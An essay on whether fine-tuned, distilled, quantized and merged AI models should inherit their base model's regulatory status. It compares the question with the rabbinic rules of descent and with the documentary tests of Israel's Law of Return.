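# Should fine-tuned, distilled and merged AI models inherit the regulatory status of their base model? A comparison with matrilineal descent and Israel's Law of Return

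## How one AI model is made from another, and why its legal status is in question

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers start from a model that someone else has already trained. The model they start from is called the base model, and any model they make from it is a derivative model.

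Governments have begun to apply legal rules to particular AI models. A legislature may impose duties on the developer of a very large model, or a government may forbid its agencies to buy models from a certain supplier. When someone releases a new model made from one of these, the question is whether the same rule applies to it.

Two models from Perplexity, an American search company, show why a derived model's legal status can be unclear. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. Perplexity trained R1 further to remove what it calls Chinese Communist Party censorship, and named the result R1 1776. It then used R1 1776 to train a smaller model, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, built on the American company Meta's Llama family of models. If a government banned its agencies from using DeepSeek's models, the ban would clearly cover R1, but the other two would be harder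 to classify. R1 1776 has an American publisher, but its weights are DeepSeek's with some alterations. The Llama model has Meta's weights, and DeepSeek did not help make it, but it was trained using a modified DeepSeek model.

Status by descent is a much older legal problem than AI. Under the matrilineal principle of halakha, Jewish religious law, the child of one Jewish parent takes the mother's status. Israel's Law of Return, passed in 1950 and amended in 1970, gives Jews and some of their relatives the right to immigrate, and officials must establish ancestry from documents. Both laws required decisions about which kind of descent counts and what proves it, and a rule for derivative models requires the same decisions.

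Such a rule could apply to a very large number of models. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a public site where developers share models, and its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. Three of the thirty models then trending on that page were other publishers' versions of a single DeepSeek model. Two of the three had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, labels that publishers use when they have removed a model's tendency to refuse requests.

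### Ways of making a derivative

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights, usually on far less data than the original training used. The developer starts with a complete copy of the base model's weights and trains it on new examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Each round of training shifts the weights a little. Only the accumulated shift is new, and it tends to be small. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool for tracing where a model's weights came from. It relies on an earlier finding that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the direction of the weights when they are treated as a single long vector.

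An adapter has much the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning but leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The developer trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the base model's calculations as it runs. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, the adjustment to a table of weights is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, the thin tables might measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so the developer trains and publishes only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original table's size. An adapter file contains none of the base model's weights but does not work without them. A user either loads both or permanently adds the adjustment to the base weights, which produces an ordinary fine-tuned model.

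Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It changes the weights only by rounding them. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, with the original. The copy took up 4.4 gigabytes, while a full-precision model of that size takes roughly 15. The two scored 0.998 for similarity, on a scale where 1 means that the weights point in exactly the same direction. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Pruning, a related technique, shrinks a model by deleting weights that contribute little.

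In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to an existing model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to produce answers like the teacher's. No weights pass from the teacher to the student, which can have any size and internal design. Because the developer needs only the teacher's answers, even a model available to the public only through a paid service can be a teacher.

Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models with little or no new training. The simplest method averages the weights number by number, which requires parents of the same shape. In practice the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model, and Bin Adil and Aamir put the similarity between such parents at 0.99 or higher. Some popular methods discard a random part of each parent's changes to the base model before adding up the rest, but they show that nearly all of these methods amount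 to a weighted sum of the parents, in which only the choice of proportions is new.

Adapters seem to be the most common of these products, at least for Qwen, the most widely copied family of models, from the Chinese company Alibaba. An undated table on the Hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 quantized copies. It shows zero merges for all twenty organisations listed, but merging has its own software and a large following on the Hub, so the count evidently misses them.

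Other totals for Qwen disagree by a factor of two. Alibaba told Bloomberg in August 2026 that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face's report that summer, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448 on the Hub, with 180 to 210 more added each day. By the end of November the figure had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Alibaba may be counting models hosted elsewhere or defining "derivative" more loosely. A statute that used the word without defining it would leave similar doubt about which models it covered.

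### Descent by weights and descent by outputs

Fine-tuning, adapters, quantization, pruning and merging all start with the weights of an earlier model, creating a link called descent by weights. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, creating a link called descent by outputs. A single model can descend from one model by weights and from another by outputs. The best-known public examples are six small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

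R1 has 671 billion weights, too many for most users to run. To give smaller models some of its reasoning ability, DeepSeek took existing open models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights and fine-tuned them on 800,000 samples that it had curated with R1. According to DeepSeek's model card, the page that describes a release, four of the six models started from Qwen weights and two from Llama weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, started from the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 and was trained on outputs from R1, so it is both a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 and a distillation of R1.

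The licences follow both lines of descent. DeepSeek publishes the R1 series under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but notes on its model card that the Llama-based models were originally licensed under Meta's own licences and the Qwen-based ones under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA, which distributes the 8-billion-weight Llama version, lists both the MIT licence and Meta's licence. NVIDIA gives the model's parent as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, whereas DeepSeek gives it as the plain base version. So the records conflict even for one of the most closely watched families of derivatives, and most models on the Hub have no recorded parent.

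Descent can span several generations. R1 is itself a derivative, which DeepSeek trained from its earlier DeepSeek-V3-Base. Kaleto's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-NVFP4* describes a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight Llama student, published by a user of the Hub. That copy is one generation below the student and two below both Meta's Llama 3.3 and R1. It descends from Llama 3.3 through weights at both steps, and from R1 through outputs at the first step and weights at the second.

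A model's lineage is the whole chain, or often network, of models from which it descends by either route. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2,142,823 model repositories on the Hub as they stood in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 parent-child links. These links look more like a tangle than a set of family trees, with dense clusters around the most popular models.

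### Covered, banned and cleared

What a derivative stands to inherit depends on the rule, and three kinds of status matter here.

A model has covered status when a law imposes duties on its developer, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. If fine-tuned models inherit that status, a hospital or a two-person company that fine-tunes a covered model may take on duties that the legislature wrote with a handful of very large firms in mind.

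A model has banned status if a law forbids some buyers or users to use it. The ban may depend on the supplier, as with a rule against government purchases, or on the place of use. Rai mentions, for example, a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American developers released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantized copies, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. If every derivative inherited a ban on Chinese models, the ban would cover most of the biggest American open releases of those months. It would also cover many models that hardly anyone uses, since 85.6 per cent of all models on the Hub have been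 downloaded fewer than 200 times.

Cleared status belongs to a model or product that a regulator or other authority has accepted as safe enough to sell or use. Covered and banned status burden a derivative, so its developer has a reason to play down the connection with the base model, but cleared status is an advantage, and a developer who could inherit it would advertise the connection. An inheritance rule that is cautious for burdens is therefore lenient for clearances. If an authority had cleared the DeepSeek model that was trending in October, and clearance had passed automatically to everything made from it, the versions modified to remove its refusals would also have counted as cleared.

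### Six example models

Rules are easier to compare using a small invented lineage, because real ones are untidy. Suppose a law covers every model whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures how much computing the training used.

| Model | What its developer did | Link to B | Point at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Trained it from nothing with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | – | Covered |
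| F | Fine-tuned B with 10²³ FLOP | By weights | Very little new computing |
| D | Trained a small student on B's outputs with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | By outputs | Has none of B's weights |
| X | Fine-tuned B separately | By weights | Comes from a supplier whose models the government may not buy |
| M | Averaged F and X, 70 to 30 | By weights, through both parents | One parent has banned status |
| E | Made it at the end of a chain of seven derivations from B | Seven generations down | The records of the chain are lost |

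F's developer used one three-thousandth of the computing that went into B. Whether the law covers F depends on which computing a regulator counts. F's total is 10²³ FLOP if only the new work counts, which is one-thousandth of the threshold, but 3.001 × 10²⁶ FLOP if B's computing is included, which is well above it. D took twenty times as much new computing as F, which is still only one-fiftieth of the threshold. It is less clear that B's computing should count toward D's total, because D's developer used B's answers but not its weights.

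M repays a line of algebra. Write F as B + f, where f is the change that fine-tuning made to B's weights, and write X as B + x in the same way. Then

M = 0.7F + 0.3X = B + 0.7f + 0.3x.

Averaging keeps the base model in full and shrinks only the two sets of changes. Judged by its weights, M is as much a descendant of B as F is. The banned supplier contributed the term 0.3x, and a rule on banned models has to either ignore that contribution as too small or treat it as enough to make M a banned model. Averaging also takes almost no computing, so a regulator who counts only new computing would count almost none for M.

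Seven generations is a realistic depth at which to lose track of E's ancestry. Xu and colleagues followed models whose publishers had attached ethical restrictions on use, and checked whether the position of models derived from them could still be determined from public records. At the seventh generation, it could be determined for 9 per cent of models.

Lawmakers can take three positions on models like these. The first is that a derivative should take the status of its base model, however much its developer has changed it. The second is that its status should depend on the extent of the changes, so that a light fine-tune keeps the old status and a thorough rebuild is assessed afresh. The third is that regulators should ignore ancestry and judge each model, or each developer, directly.

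## How Jewish law passes status through one parent

The matrilineal principle is only one of halakha's rules of descent. Which parent determines a child's status depends on the kind of status and on whether the parents could have married each other.

The main text is Mishnah Kiddushin 3:12. The Mishnah is the collection of rabbinic law that took shape around the year 200, and Kiddushin is its tractate on betrothal, the act that binds a couple in marriage under Jewish law. Paragraph 3:12 sorts couples by whether a betrothal between them would be valid and whether it would break a commandment of the Torah, the five books of Moses.

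### The four cases

If a marriage is valid and breaks no commandment, the child takes the father's status. Sefaria's annotated translation, *Mishnah Kiddushin 3*, gives examples of marriages among priests, Levites and Israelites, the three hereditary classes of Jews. Priests trace their descent to Aaron, the brother of Moses, and Levites to the rest of the tribe of Levi. All other Jews are Israelites. A priest's sons are priests even if he marries an Israelite's daughter, but if a priest's daughter marries an Israelite, their sons are Israelites.

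Some marriages are forbidden but valid. A priest may not marry a divorced woman, but if he does, the marriage is valid. The child of such a marriage follows the parent whose status is flawed, whether that is the father or the mother. The son of a priest and a divorced woman is therefore not a priest, and their daughter may not marry a priest. Lawmakers face a similar choice when a merged model has one banned parent, because they must decide whether the merged model is banned too.

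Other unions cannot be marriages, even though the woman could marry someone else. A woman cannot become betrothed to her brother, for example, and if she has a child by him, the child is a mamzer. Cohen (1985), in *The Origins of the Matrilineal Principle in Rabbinic Law*, leaves the word untranslated because "bastard" and "illegitimate" come from a different legal system. A mamzer is a Jew but may not marry a native-born Jew, and the children of a mamzer who does so are also mamzerim. A child whose parents were unmarried but free to marry each other is not a mamzer and follows the father as usual.

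The last case is a woman who cannot contract a valid Jewish marriage with anyone. The Mishnah's examples are a gentile woman and a "Canaanite maidservant", meaning a non-Jewish slave in a Jewish household. Her child takes her status as a gentile or slave even if the father is a Jew, and the law treats the child as having no father.

This last case is the only one in which the mother's status decides the matter simply because she is the mother. The matrilineal principle is therefore an exception in a system that mostly follows the father. According to a maxim in the Talmud, the later record of rabbinic debate on the Mishnah, only the father's family counts as family. A person can need the mother for Jewish status and the father for priesthood. The son of a priest and a gentile woman is neither a priest nor a Jew. Under settled law, the son of a priest's daughter and a gentile man is a Jew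 but has no claim to the priesthood.

The rabbis saw that one of these rules could be used to escape another. A mamzer who marries a Jew has mamzer children, who pass on the status in the same way, generation after generation. In the next paragraph of the Mishnah, Rabbi Tarfon proposes a way out. If the mamzer marries a maidservant, their child is a slave like her, and if the owner then frees the child, the child is free and not a mamzer. Rabbi Eliezer objected that the child would be both a slave and a mamzer. Later authorities sided with Tarfon, so a status that could pass down forever could also end in one generation if the other parent was subject to a different rule.

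### Finding the rule in scripture

The Mishnah's editors gave no reason for following the mother. Later rabbis in the Babylonian Talmud (Kiddushin 68b) look for one in Deuteronomy 7:3-4. These verses forbid Israelites to give a daughter to a gentile's son or take a gentile's daughter for their own son, because "he will turn away your son from following Me".

The argument depends on the word "he". It can only mean the daughter's gentile husband, so the "son" at risk must be their child, the reader's grandson. Rabbi Yohanan, citing Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai, concluded that the Torah counts a grandchild born to a Jewish woman as "your son" and a child born to a gentile woman as "her son". Another rabbi, Ravina, inferred from this that a Jewish daughter's child by a gentile man belongs to the people of Israel.

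Someone then objected that these verses concern only the seven nations of Canaan. One answer was that the stated reason, the danger of turning a child away, applies to gentiles of any nation. Many rabbis refused to extend a law by appealing to its reason, so the discussion moves to Deuteronomy 21. There an Israelite may marry a captive woman only "after that", meaning after a set procedure. The rabbis inferred that no betrothal with her could take effect earlier. Two verses later, the text describes a man whose two wives "have borne him children". According to Sefaria's translation of the passage, the rabbis inferred from this that children are borne "to him" only where the woman could be his wife, and that otherwise they take their mother's status.

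Few modern historians would accept that the rule began with these verses, and Cohen cites a medieval rabbi who found none of the proofs convincing. In a passage quoted by the journal Azure, Yehiel Jacob Weinberg, a leading German rabbi of the early twentieth century, asked why a child takes its mother's status and conceded that the answer was "not quite clear".

### The child of a Jewish mother and a gentile father

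Ravina's corollary covers a couple that Kiddushin 3:12 omits, a Jewish woman and a gentile man. She cannot be betrothed to him but can be betrothed to other men, which seems to make her child a mamzer, like the child of incest. Under Yevamot 7:5, another passage of the Mishnah, the child is a mamzer.

The rabbis of the Talmud argued for generations about the status of a child with a Jewish mother and a gentile father. One argument, at Kiddushin 68b, was that the rule on mamzerim concerns a man who is forbidden to a particular woman. A gentile cannot be betrothed to any Jewish woman, so the rule does not apply to him, and the child is "disqualified", a lesser defect. The law eventually settled on treating the child as a Jew in full standing. Cohen says the reason for this reversal still needs investigation. Some medieval commentators, including Rashi, read one of the early opinions as making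 the child a gentile, a reading Cohen regards as a wilful distortion.

Rabbis disagreed much less about the child of a Jewish father and a gentile mother. One rabbi, Jacob of Kefar Neburya, apparently thought such a boy was Jewish enough to be circumcised on the Sabbath, but he withdrew the opinion when a colleague cited the book of Ezra against it. The two halves of the matrilineal principle therefore have separate histories.

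### Where the rule came from

In the Bible, a child's status usually follows the father's. In *Le fondement historique de la matrilinéarité juive*, a French translation of his essay, Cohen cites Joseph's Egyptian wife, Moses's Midianite wife and Solomon's many foreign wives. A foreign woman joined her husband's people by marrying him, and nobody doubted that her children were Israelites. The matrilineal rule is also missing from the Dead Sea Scrolls and the writings of Philo, Paul and Josephus. It first appears clearly in the Mishnah, in passages that Cohen dates to roughly 80 to 120 CE.

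Many historians have credited the maternal rule to Ezra, the leader who tried to expel about a hundred foreign wives and their children from Jerusalem around 458 BCE. But Ezra may have required two Jewish parents, and later writers show no knowledge of a maternal rule. *Patrilineal or Matrilineal Genealogy in Israel after Ezra* (Heger, 2012) rejects the attribution and argues that Ezra expelled the children to reduce pagan influence, even though they were Jewish.

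Cohen argues that doubt about paternity, a popular explanation for the matrilineal rule, does not account for it, because paternity is no more doubtful in a mixed marriage than in a marriage between Jews, where the child follows the father. Some rabbis even accepted an unmarried mother's word that the father of her child was a priest. The mother's closeness to her child does not explain the rule either, since ancient legal systems based no such rule on it and the rabbis made the father responsible for the child's education.

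Another theory attributes the rule to compassion for Jewish women whom Roman soldiers raped during the revolts of 66–70 and 132–135. But the original ruling made their children mamzerim, which was arguably worse than making them gentiles, because a gentile can convert. The rule might also have been meant to discourage intermarriage, but requiring two Jewish parents would have done that better, and intermarriage seems to have been rare in Judea anyway. Cohen is also unpersuaded that the rule survived from a primitive society organised through mothers, because it would have had to leave no trace for a thousand years or more before appearing in the Mishnah.

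The best-supported explanation is Roman law. Children took their father's status if their parents had *conubium*, the capacity to contract a full legal marriage with each other, and their mother's status if they did not. A male citizen's child by a foreign woman was therefore a foreigner, and his child by a slave was a slave. The same rule would have made a Roman woman's child by a foreigner Roman, but the Minician law, apparently from the first century BCE, gave that child the father's lower status. The Mishnah's rules have a similar structure, including a penalty for a woman who has a child by an outsider.

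Cohen also considers whether the matrilineal rule arose within rabbinic thought, from the laws on forbidden mixtures. Leviticus forbids crossbreeding different animals, so the rabbis had to decide what kind of animal a mule was. Rabbi Judah held that a mule belongs to its mother's kind, while other sages treated all mules as a kind of their own. If Rabbi Judah's view prevailed in the Mishnah, its editors classified the offspring of mixed unions by the mother in both animals and humans. Cohen declines to choose between the two explanations and suggests that both may be true in the conclusion of the 1985 article, which the blog post *On matrilineal descent* (2007) reproduces.

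*Rabbinic Evidence for the Spread of Roman Legal Education in the Provinces* (Furstenberg, 2025) reviews two objections to the Roman theory. Joseph Mélèze Modrzejewski prefers a demographic cause, the catastrophe that followed the second revolt. Ranon Katzoff points to an underlying difference between the two systems: a Roman father had no legal tie to a child born outside a valid marriage, whereas in halakha even a child of incest inherits from the father and must honour him.

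Furstenberg himself argues that the rabbis borrowed the classification and kept their existing rules. The four cases closely match passages in Roman legal handbooks but fit Jewish law badly. The child of a High Priest and a widow supposedly "follows" the flawed parent, but the flaw is widowhood, which a child can't inherit. Elsewhere in the Mishnah, the rabbis define a mamzer by how serious the parents' sin was, without mentioning the capacity to marry. In the Talmud (translated on Sefaria), Rabbi Yosei says that a convert may marry a female mamzer but that their child is a mamzer, which contradicts the rule on fathers. Furstenberg's account seems the most convincing because it explains both the Roman wording and the poor fit, but it leaves the age of the underlying rule less certain. He suggests that the rule on gentile mothers reflects the practice of Greek cities, many of which denied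 citizenship to the children of foreign women, but admits that part of this reconstruction is conjecture.

### Joining and leaving

A person can also become a Jew by converting, which requires immersion in a ritual bath before a rabbinic court and, for men, circumcision. Conversion for women as an act separate from marriage developed late, and Cohen thinks it helped the matrilineal principle emerge. Once a woman could become Jewish without marrying a Jew, rabbis could determine her status independently of her husband's and derive her children's status from hers. Any children she has after converting are Jews by birth, and her daughters pass that status to their own children. A court may also convert an infant, who can reject the conversion on reaching religious adulthood.

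Leaving is much harder. According to the Talmud (Sanhedrin 44a), an Israelite who has sinned is still an Israelite, and medieval authorities applied this to Jews who had adopted another religion. Even a convert who returns to a former religion counts as a lapsed Jew, and his betrothal of a Jewish woman is binding. In the mainstream view, the children of a woman who abandons Judaism are Jewish, and so are her daughters' children, even if none of them ever practises it. Israel's Supreme Court took a different view when it interpreted the Law of Return.

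The rabbis sometimes let an inherited status lapse for a whole population. The Torah bars certain neighbouring peoples from marrying into Israel. *Patrilineal and Matrilineal Descent*, an October 1983 legal opinion from the Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), which represents Reform rabbis, cites the Mishnah's reason for dropping these bans: the Assyrian king Sennacherib had mixed the nations so thoroughly that the old categories no longer applied. Rabbi Assi raised the opposite worry, that a gentile who betrothed a Jewish woman might descend from the ten lost tribes of Israel, which could make the betrothal valid. According to one reply in the Talmud, the sages had already declared the lost tribes to be gentiles.

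### When there are two possible mothers

For most of the history of halakha, the woman who conceived a child also gave birth to it. Egg donation and surrogacy now allow one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the pregnancy. If only one of them is Jewish, the rule that a child follows the mother does not determine the child's status.

In *Maternal Identity*, an opinion for the Conservative movement, Mackler argues that a child takes its Jewish status from the woman who gives birth to it, even if another woman provided the egg. The main precedent is the case of a gentile woman who converts while pregnant. Her child is Jewish, although she was still a gentile when she conceived it from her own egg. One possible objection is that her immersion converts the foetus too, which would make the case irrelevant to egg donation.

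Others argue from a story about Jacob's wives, Leah and Rachel. In one ancient Aramaic version, God exchanged the foetuses in their wombs, so that Rachel gave birth to Joseph, whom Leah had conceived. Since Joseph counts as Rachel's son, the woman who gives birth appears to be the mother. The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Maternal Identity* gives this argument and objections to it, including that the Jerusalem Talmud has a different tradition about Leah's pregnancy.

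*Ovum donation, homograft of an ovary and gestational surrogacy* (2022) reports that most Orthodox authorities used to consider the birth mother the legal mother, but that leading authorities have more recently tended to favour the genetic mother. *Surrogate Motherhood Revisited* (2011) reports the same change. Rabbi Waldenberg favoured the birth mother, while Rabbi Nebenzahl considers the egg donor the only legal mother. There is still no consensus, so many families have the baby converted as a precaution. A later paper from the Conservative movement's Rabbinical Assembly objects to this practice because immersing a child implies that the child was not born Jewish.

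The disagreement arose because a new technique separated two facts that had always gone together, not because the law changed. As a result, the word "mother" no longer identified one person. A statute that refers to "the base model" could become ambiguous in the same way when a developer takes weights from one model and trains them on the outputs of another.

### The Reform and Karaite alternatives

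On 15 March 1983, the American Reform rabbis of the CCAR adopted *Status of Children of Mixed Marriages*. The resolution gives a child with one Jewish parent a "presumption of Jewish descent", whether that parent is the mother or the father. The family must then establish the child's status through "appropriate and timely public and formal acts of identification", such as giving the child a Hebrew name, Torah study and a bar or bat mitzvah.

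The rabbis' main reason was that tens of thousands of Jews had married non-Jews, and the non-Jewish relatives were often a large part of a child's life. Nobody could assume any longer that a mother's religion determined whether her child would be raised Jewish. The rabbis also cited the biblical practice of passing status through the father. In the October opinion, CCAR added the Reform commitment to equality between men and women, and argued that the ancient rabbis had themselves changed the rules of descent to meet the needs of their time.

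The Reform resolution is stricter than halakha in one respect, though it is often described as a relaxation. Under halakha, a person with a Jewish mother and a gentile father is a Jew even without a Jewish upbringing, but the resolution does not treat that person's Jewish status as established. It does recognize someone with only a Jewish father who went through Jewish schooling and a bar mitzvah, whom halakha considers a gentile. The resolution changed less for children of Jewish fathers, because the movement's 1961 manual already accepted them without formal conversion if they attended a Jewish school through to confirmation.

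In *Patrilineal Descent 1983* (1983), the Orthodox Rabbinical Council of America accused the Reform conference of destroying the unity of the Jewish people and encouraging intermarriage. Conservative rabbis later voted that departing from matrilineal descent was inconsistent with membership of their association, according to JTA's *Rabbinical Assembly Goes on Record Against Patrilineal Descent*. In 1968, the smaller Reconstructionist movement had adopted a policy much like the Reform one, as JTA's *Reconstructionists Reconfirm Ruling on Patrilineal Descent* notes. Because the movements disagree, a person whom one synagogue recognises as Jewish may not be recognised as Jewish by another.

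Karaite Jews, who accept the Hebrew Bible but not the authority of rabbinic tradition, pass Jewish status through the father. Beta-Gershom's *Who is born a Jew?* traces their disagreement with Orthodox Jews to Deuteronomy 7:3-4 and Leviticus 24:10-16, which both groups rely on. The Leviticus passage is about a man with an Israelite mother and an Egyptian father. Karaites also argued that Ezra expelled only the foreign wives, who had not converted, and let the children stay because their fathers were Jews. CCAR cites the Karaites as a precedent but cautions that their rule may have assumed that the mother had converted.

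### What comes from an unclean animal

These rules all concern people, who can marry, convert and belong to a community. Halakha also has a rule of descent for animals, which, like AI models, can do none of these things. *The Reproduction of Species* (Neis, 2017) shows that the early rabbis discussed human and animal offspring side by side.

Under Mishnah Bekhorot 1:2, given in English on the page *בכורות פרק א׳ משנה ב׳*, Jews may eat an animal born to a kosher mother even if it looks non-kosher, but may not eat one born to a non-kosher mother even if it looks kosher, because what comes from the unclean is unclean. There is no procedure for changing the offspring's status.

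The same paragraph sets a different test for the Torah's requirement that an owner redeem a donkey's firstborn with a lamb. The duty applies only if both mother and offspring are donkeys, so a horse-like foal born to a donkey is exempt. The duty to redeem therefore depends on both ancestry and the animal's own characteristics, whereas ancestry alone decides whether people may eat the animal.

Later rabbis questioned how far the food rule went. Rabbi Shimon required the offspring of a kosher animal to resemble its mother, and Hadran's *Bekhorot 7* summarises a debate about whether a slight resemblance was enough or the head and most of the body had to match. Steinsaltz Center's *Bekhorot 7a-b* (2019) describes a further condition that the father also be kosher, though one rabbi doubted that kosher and non-kosher animals could breed at all.

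They also had to decide what "comes from" means. A kosher fish found inside a non-kosher fish is permitted because the larger fish swallowed it rather than produced it. Bees are unclean, but their honey is permitted because, according to the Talmud, they take nectar into their bodies but do not produce the honey from their own bodies.

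## How Israel's Law of Return tests ancestry with documents

In the English text on Refworld, Section 1 of the Law of Return begins "Every Jew has the right to come to this country". People who immigrate under the law can also become citizens. The government may refuse a Jew only for acting against the Jewish people, endangering public health or state security, or having a criminal past that makes him a danger to the public.

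The 1950 law did not define the word "Jew". Two court cases led the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to add a definition twenty years later.

### Rufeisen and Shalit

Oswald Rufeisen was born a Jew in Poland, was active in Zionist youth groups and saved Jews from the Nazis. He became a Catholic while in hiding during the war, and later a Carmelite monk, Brother Daniel. After moving to Israel, he applied for citizenship as a Jew, arguing that his religion was Catholicism but his nationality was Jewish.

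The Supreme Court rejected his application in December 1962 by four votes to one. Justice Moshe Silberg accepted that Rufeisen was still a Jew under halakha. But JTA's *Israel Supreme Court Rejects Convert's Application for Citizenship* (1962) reported that Silberg held the Law of Return to be a secular statute, which judges should read in light of current ideas. In everyday usage, a Jew who has become a Christian is no longer a Jew, so the secular test was stricter than the religious one.

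Silberg also compared the law with a 1953 statute on marriage and divorce in the rabbinical courts. In extracts translated by the Jewish Agency, he gives "Jew" its religious meaning in the 1953 statute and its everyday meaning in the Law of Return, so Rufeisen could be a Jew under the 1953 statute but not under the Law of Return.

Cohn, the dissenting judge in *Brother Daniel* (1962), agreed with Silberg about halakha and agreed that religious law should not govern the statute. But he found no test in the statute's text, so he thought a good-faith declaration was enough. Rufeisen became an Israeli by ordinary naturalisation in 1963, according to the Center for Israel Education.

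The second case concerned the population registry. Benjamin Shalit, an Israeli naval officer, had married a Scottish woman who was not Jewish and had no religion. He wanted the registry to list their two children as Jewish by nationality and leave the entry for religion blank. In January 1970 the court ruled for him by five votes to four.

Accounts of what the majority decided differ. According to JTA's *World Jewish Leaders Debate Israel Supreme Court Ruling*, the majority held that a person could belong to the Jewish nation without being a Jew by religion. JTA's *Shalit Children Registered As Jews; Controversy over Cabinet Ruling Mounts* reports a narrower account from the justice minister, who said the ruling was that the Interior Ministry's instructions on whom to register as a Jew were not binding law. McGonigle and Herman (2015), in *Genetic citizenship*, also read the decision narrowly,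 as one about who counts as a Jew under a particular statute. On that reading, the Knesset could reverse the result by putting the ministry's test into law.

### Sections 4A and 4B

The Knesset amended the Law of Return on 10 March 1970, by 51 votes to 14 with nine abstentions. Section 4B now defines a Jew as someone who has a Jewish mother or has converted to Judaism, and does not belong to another religion. The rule about mothers follows halakha and reverses the Shalit decision. Excluding people who belong to another religion departs from halakha but follows the Rufeisen decision.

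The Shalits later had a third child and asked the registry to list the child as "Hebrew". JTA's *High Court Rules Shalit's Third Child Not to Be Registered As Hebrew* reported that the court refused because "Hebrew" and "Jewish" meant the same thing. The three children had the same parents, but the law had changed before the third was born.

Section 4A extends the right to immigrate to a Jew's spouse, children and grandchildren, and to the spouses of those children and grandchildren. The right applies even if the Jew is dead or never lived in Israel. Supporters often justify including grandchildren by citing the Nazi racial laws, under which a single Jewish grandparent could expose a person to persecution.

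An invented family shows how the two sections work together. Aaron and Miriam are a Jewish brother and sister. They and all their descendants marry non-Jews, and nobody changes religion. Aaron's son Boris has a daughter, Vera, whose son is Max. Miriam's daughter Dina has a daughter, Noa, whose son is Tom.

| Generation | Aaron's line | Miriam's line |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Boris: not a Jew, but may immigrate under 4A | Dina: a Jew under 4B |
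| Grandchild | Vera: not a Jew, but may immigrate under 4A | Noa: a Jew under 4B |
| Great-grandchild | Max: not a Jew, and has no right of his own | Tom: a Jew under 4B |

Max and Tom each have one Jewish great-grandparent out of eight. Tom has the full right to immigrate and Max has none, because section 4A counts generations from the nearest Jew. Everyone in Miriam's line is a Jew, so the count starts again with each birth. In Aaron's line, Vera is the last person who qualifies. A similar limit on covered status would exempt model E, which is seven derivations below B, unless a model between them had become covered in its own right.

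Section 4A excludes "a person who has been a Jew and has voluntarily changed his religion". If Noa became a Christian, she would lose her right to immigrate, although she would still be a Jew under halakha. Vera would keep her right even if she were a lifelong Christian, because the exclusion applies only to people who were once Jews.

### What counts as proof

Classical Jewish law demanded little evidence of descent. In a Talmudic story (Pesachim 3b), a gentile boasts that he has eaten the Passover sacrifice in Jerusalem, though only Jews may eat it. Medieval commentators noted that nobody had asked him for proof. They inferred that people should believe a stranger who says he is a Jew, because most people who say so are telling the truth.

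In the Talmud (Kiddushin 76b), the sages similarly presume every family fit. The Mishnah tells a priest to investigate several generations of his bride's female ancestors, but one opinion in the Talmud limits this investigation to families whose descent someone has challenged.

The rabbis even chose not to expose some known defects in descent. According to Kiddushin 71a, a family of flawed descent that has mixed unnoticed into the community should stay mixed. Rabbi Yohanan said he could expose such families but would not, because great men of his generation had married into them. These flaws mostly concerned whom a Jew could marry, so the passage is weaker support for ignoring a gentile ancestor.

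The presumption in favour of a stranger who claims to be Jewish depends on most such claims being true. Intermarriage and migration have made some rabbis doubt that most still are. McGonigle and Herman cite rabbis who will not accept anyone from Russia as a Jew without seeing the birth certificates of both the person and their mother.

Israel's immigration system also relies on documents. Masa, an organisation that runs long-term programmes in Israel for young Jews from abroad, lists what applicants need to show that they qualify under the Law of Return. According to Masa (2025), a grandchild of a Jewish man must produce:

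- the applicant's own birth certificate, naming both parents
- the birth certificate of the parent who is the Jewish man's child
- the grandfather's birth certificate
- a letter from a recognised rabbi or rabbinical court explaining how the grandfather is Jewish and naming his mother

The birth certificates connect the applicant to the grandfather, and the rabbi's letter establishes that the grandfather was a Jew. Officials therefore have to apply the matrilineal principle only once, to the grandfather. The rabbi may belong to any stream of Judaism but must sign the letter by hand. The applicant's birth certificate also needs an apostille, which officially confirms that the signature on it is genuine, or an equivalent series of signatures.

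Nativ, the Israeli government office that checks the claims of applicants in the former Soviet Union, asks for a longer list of documents. It includes original birth certificates for applicants and their parents, work, military and school records going back to the grandparents, and details of blood relatives, including cousins. Such records can help because Soviet identity papers listed Jewish as a nationality. But that entry is weak evidence for a rabbinical court, since the child of a mixed marriage could take either parent's nationality.

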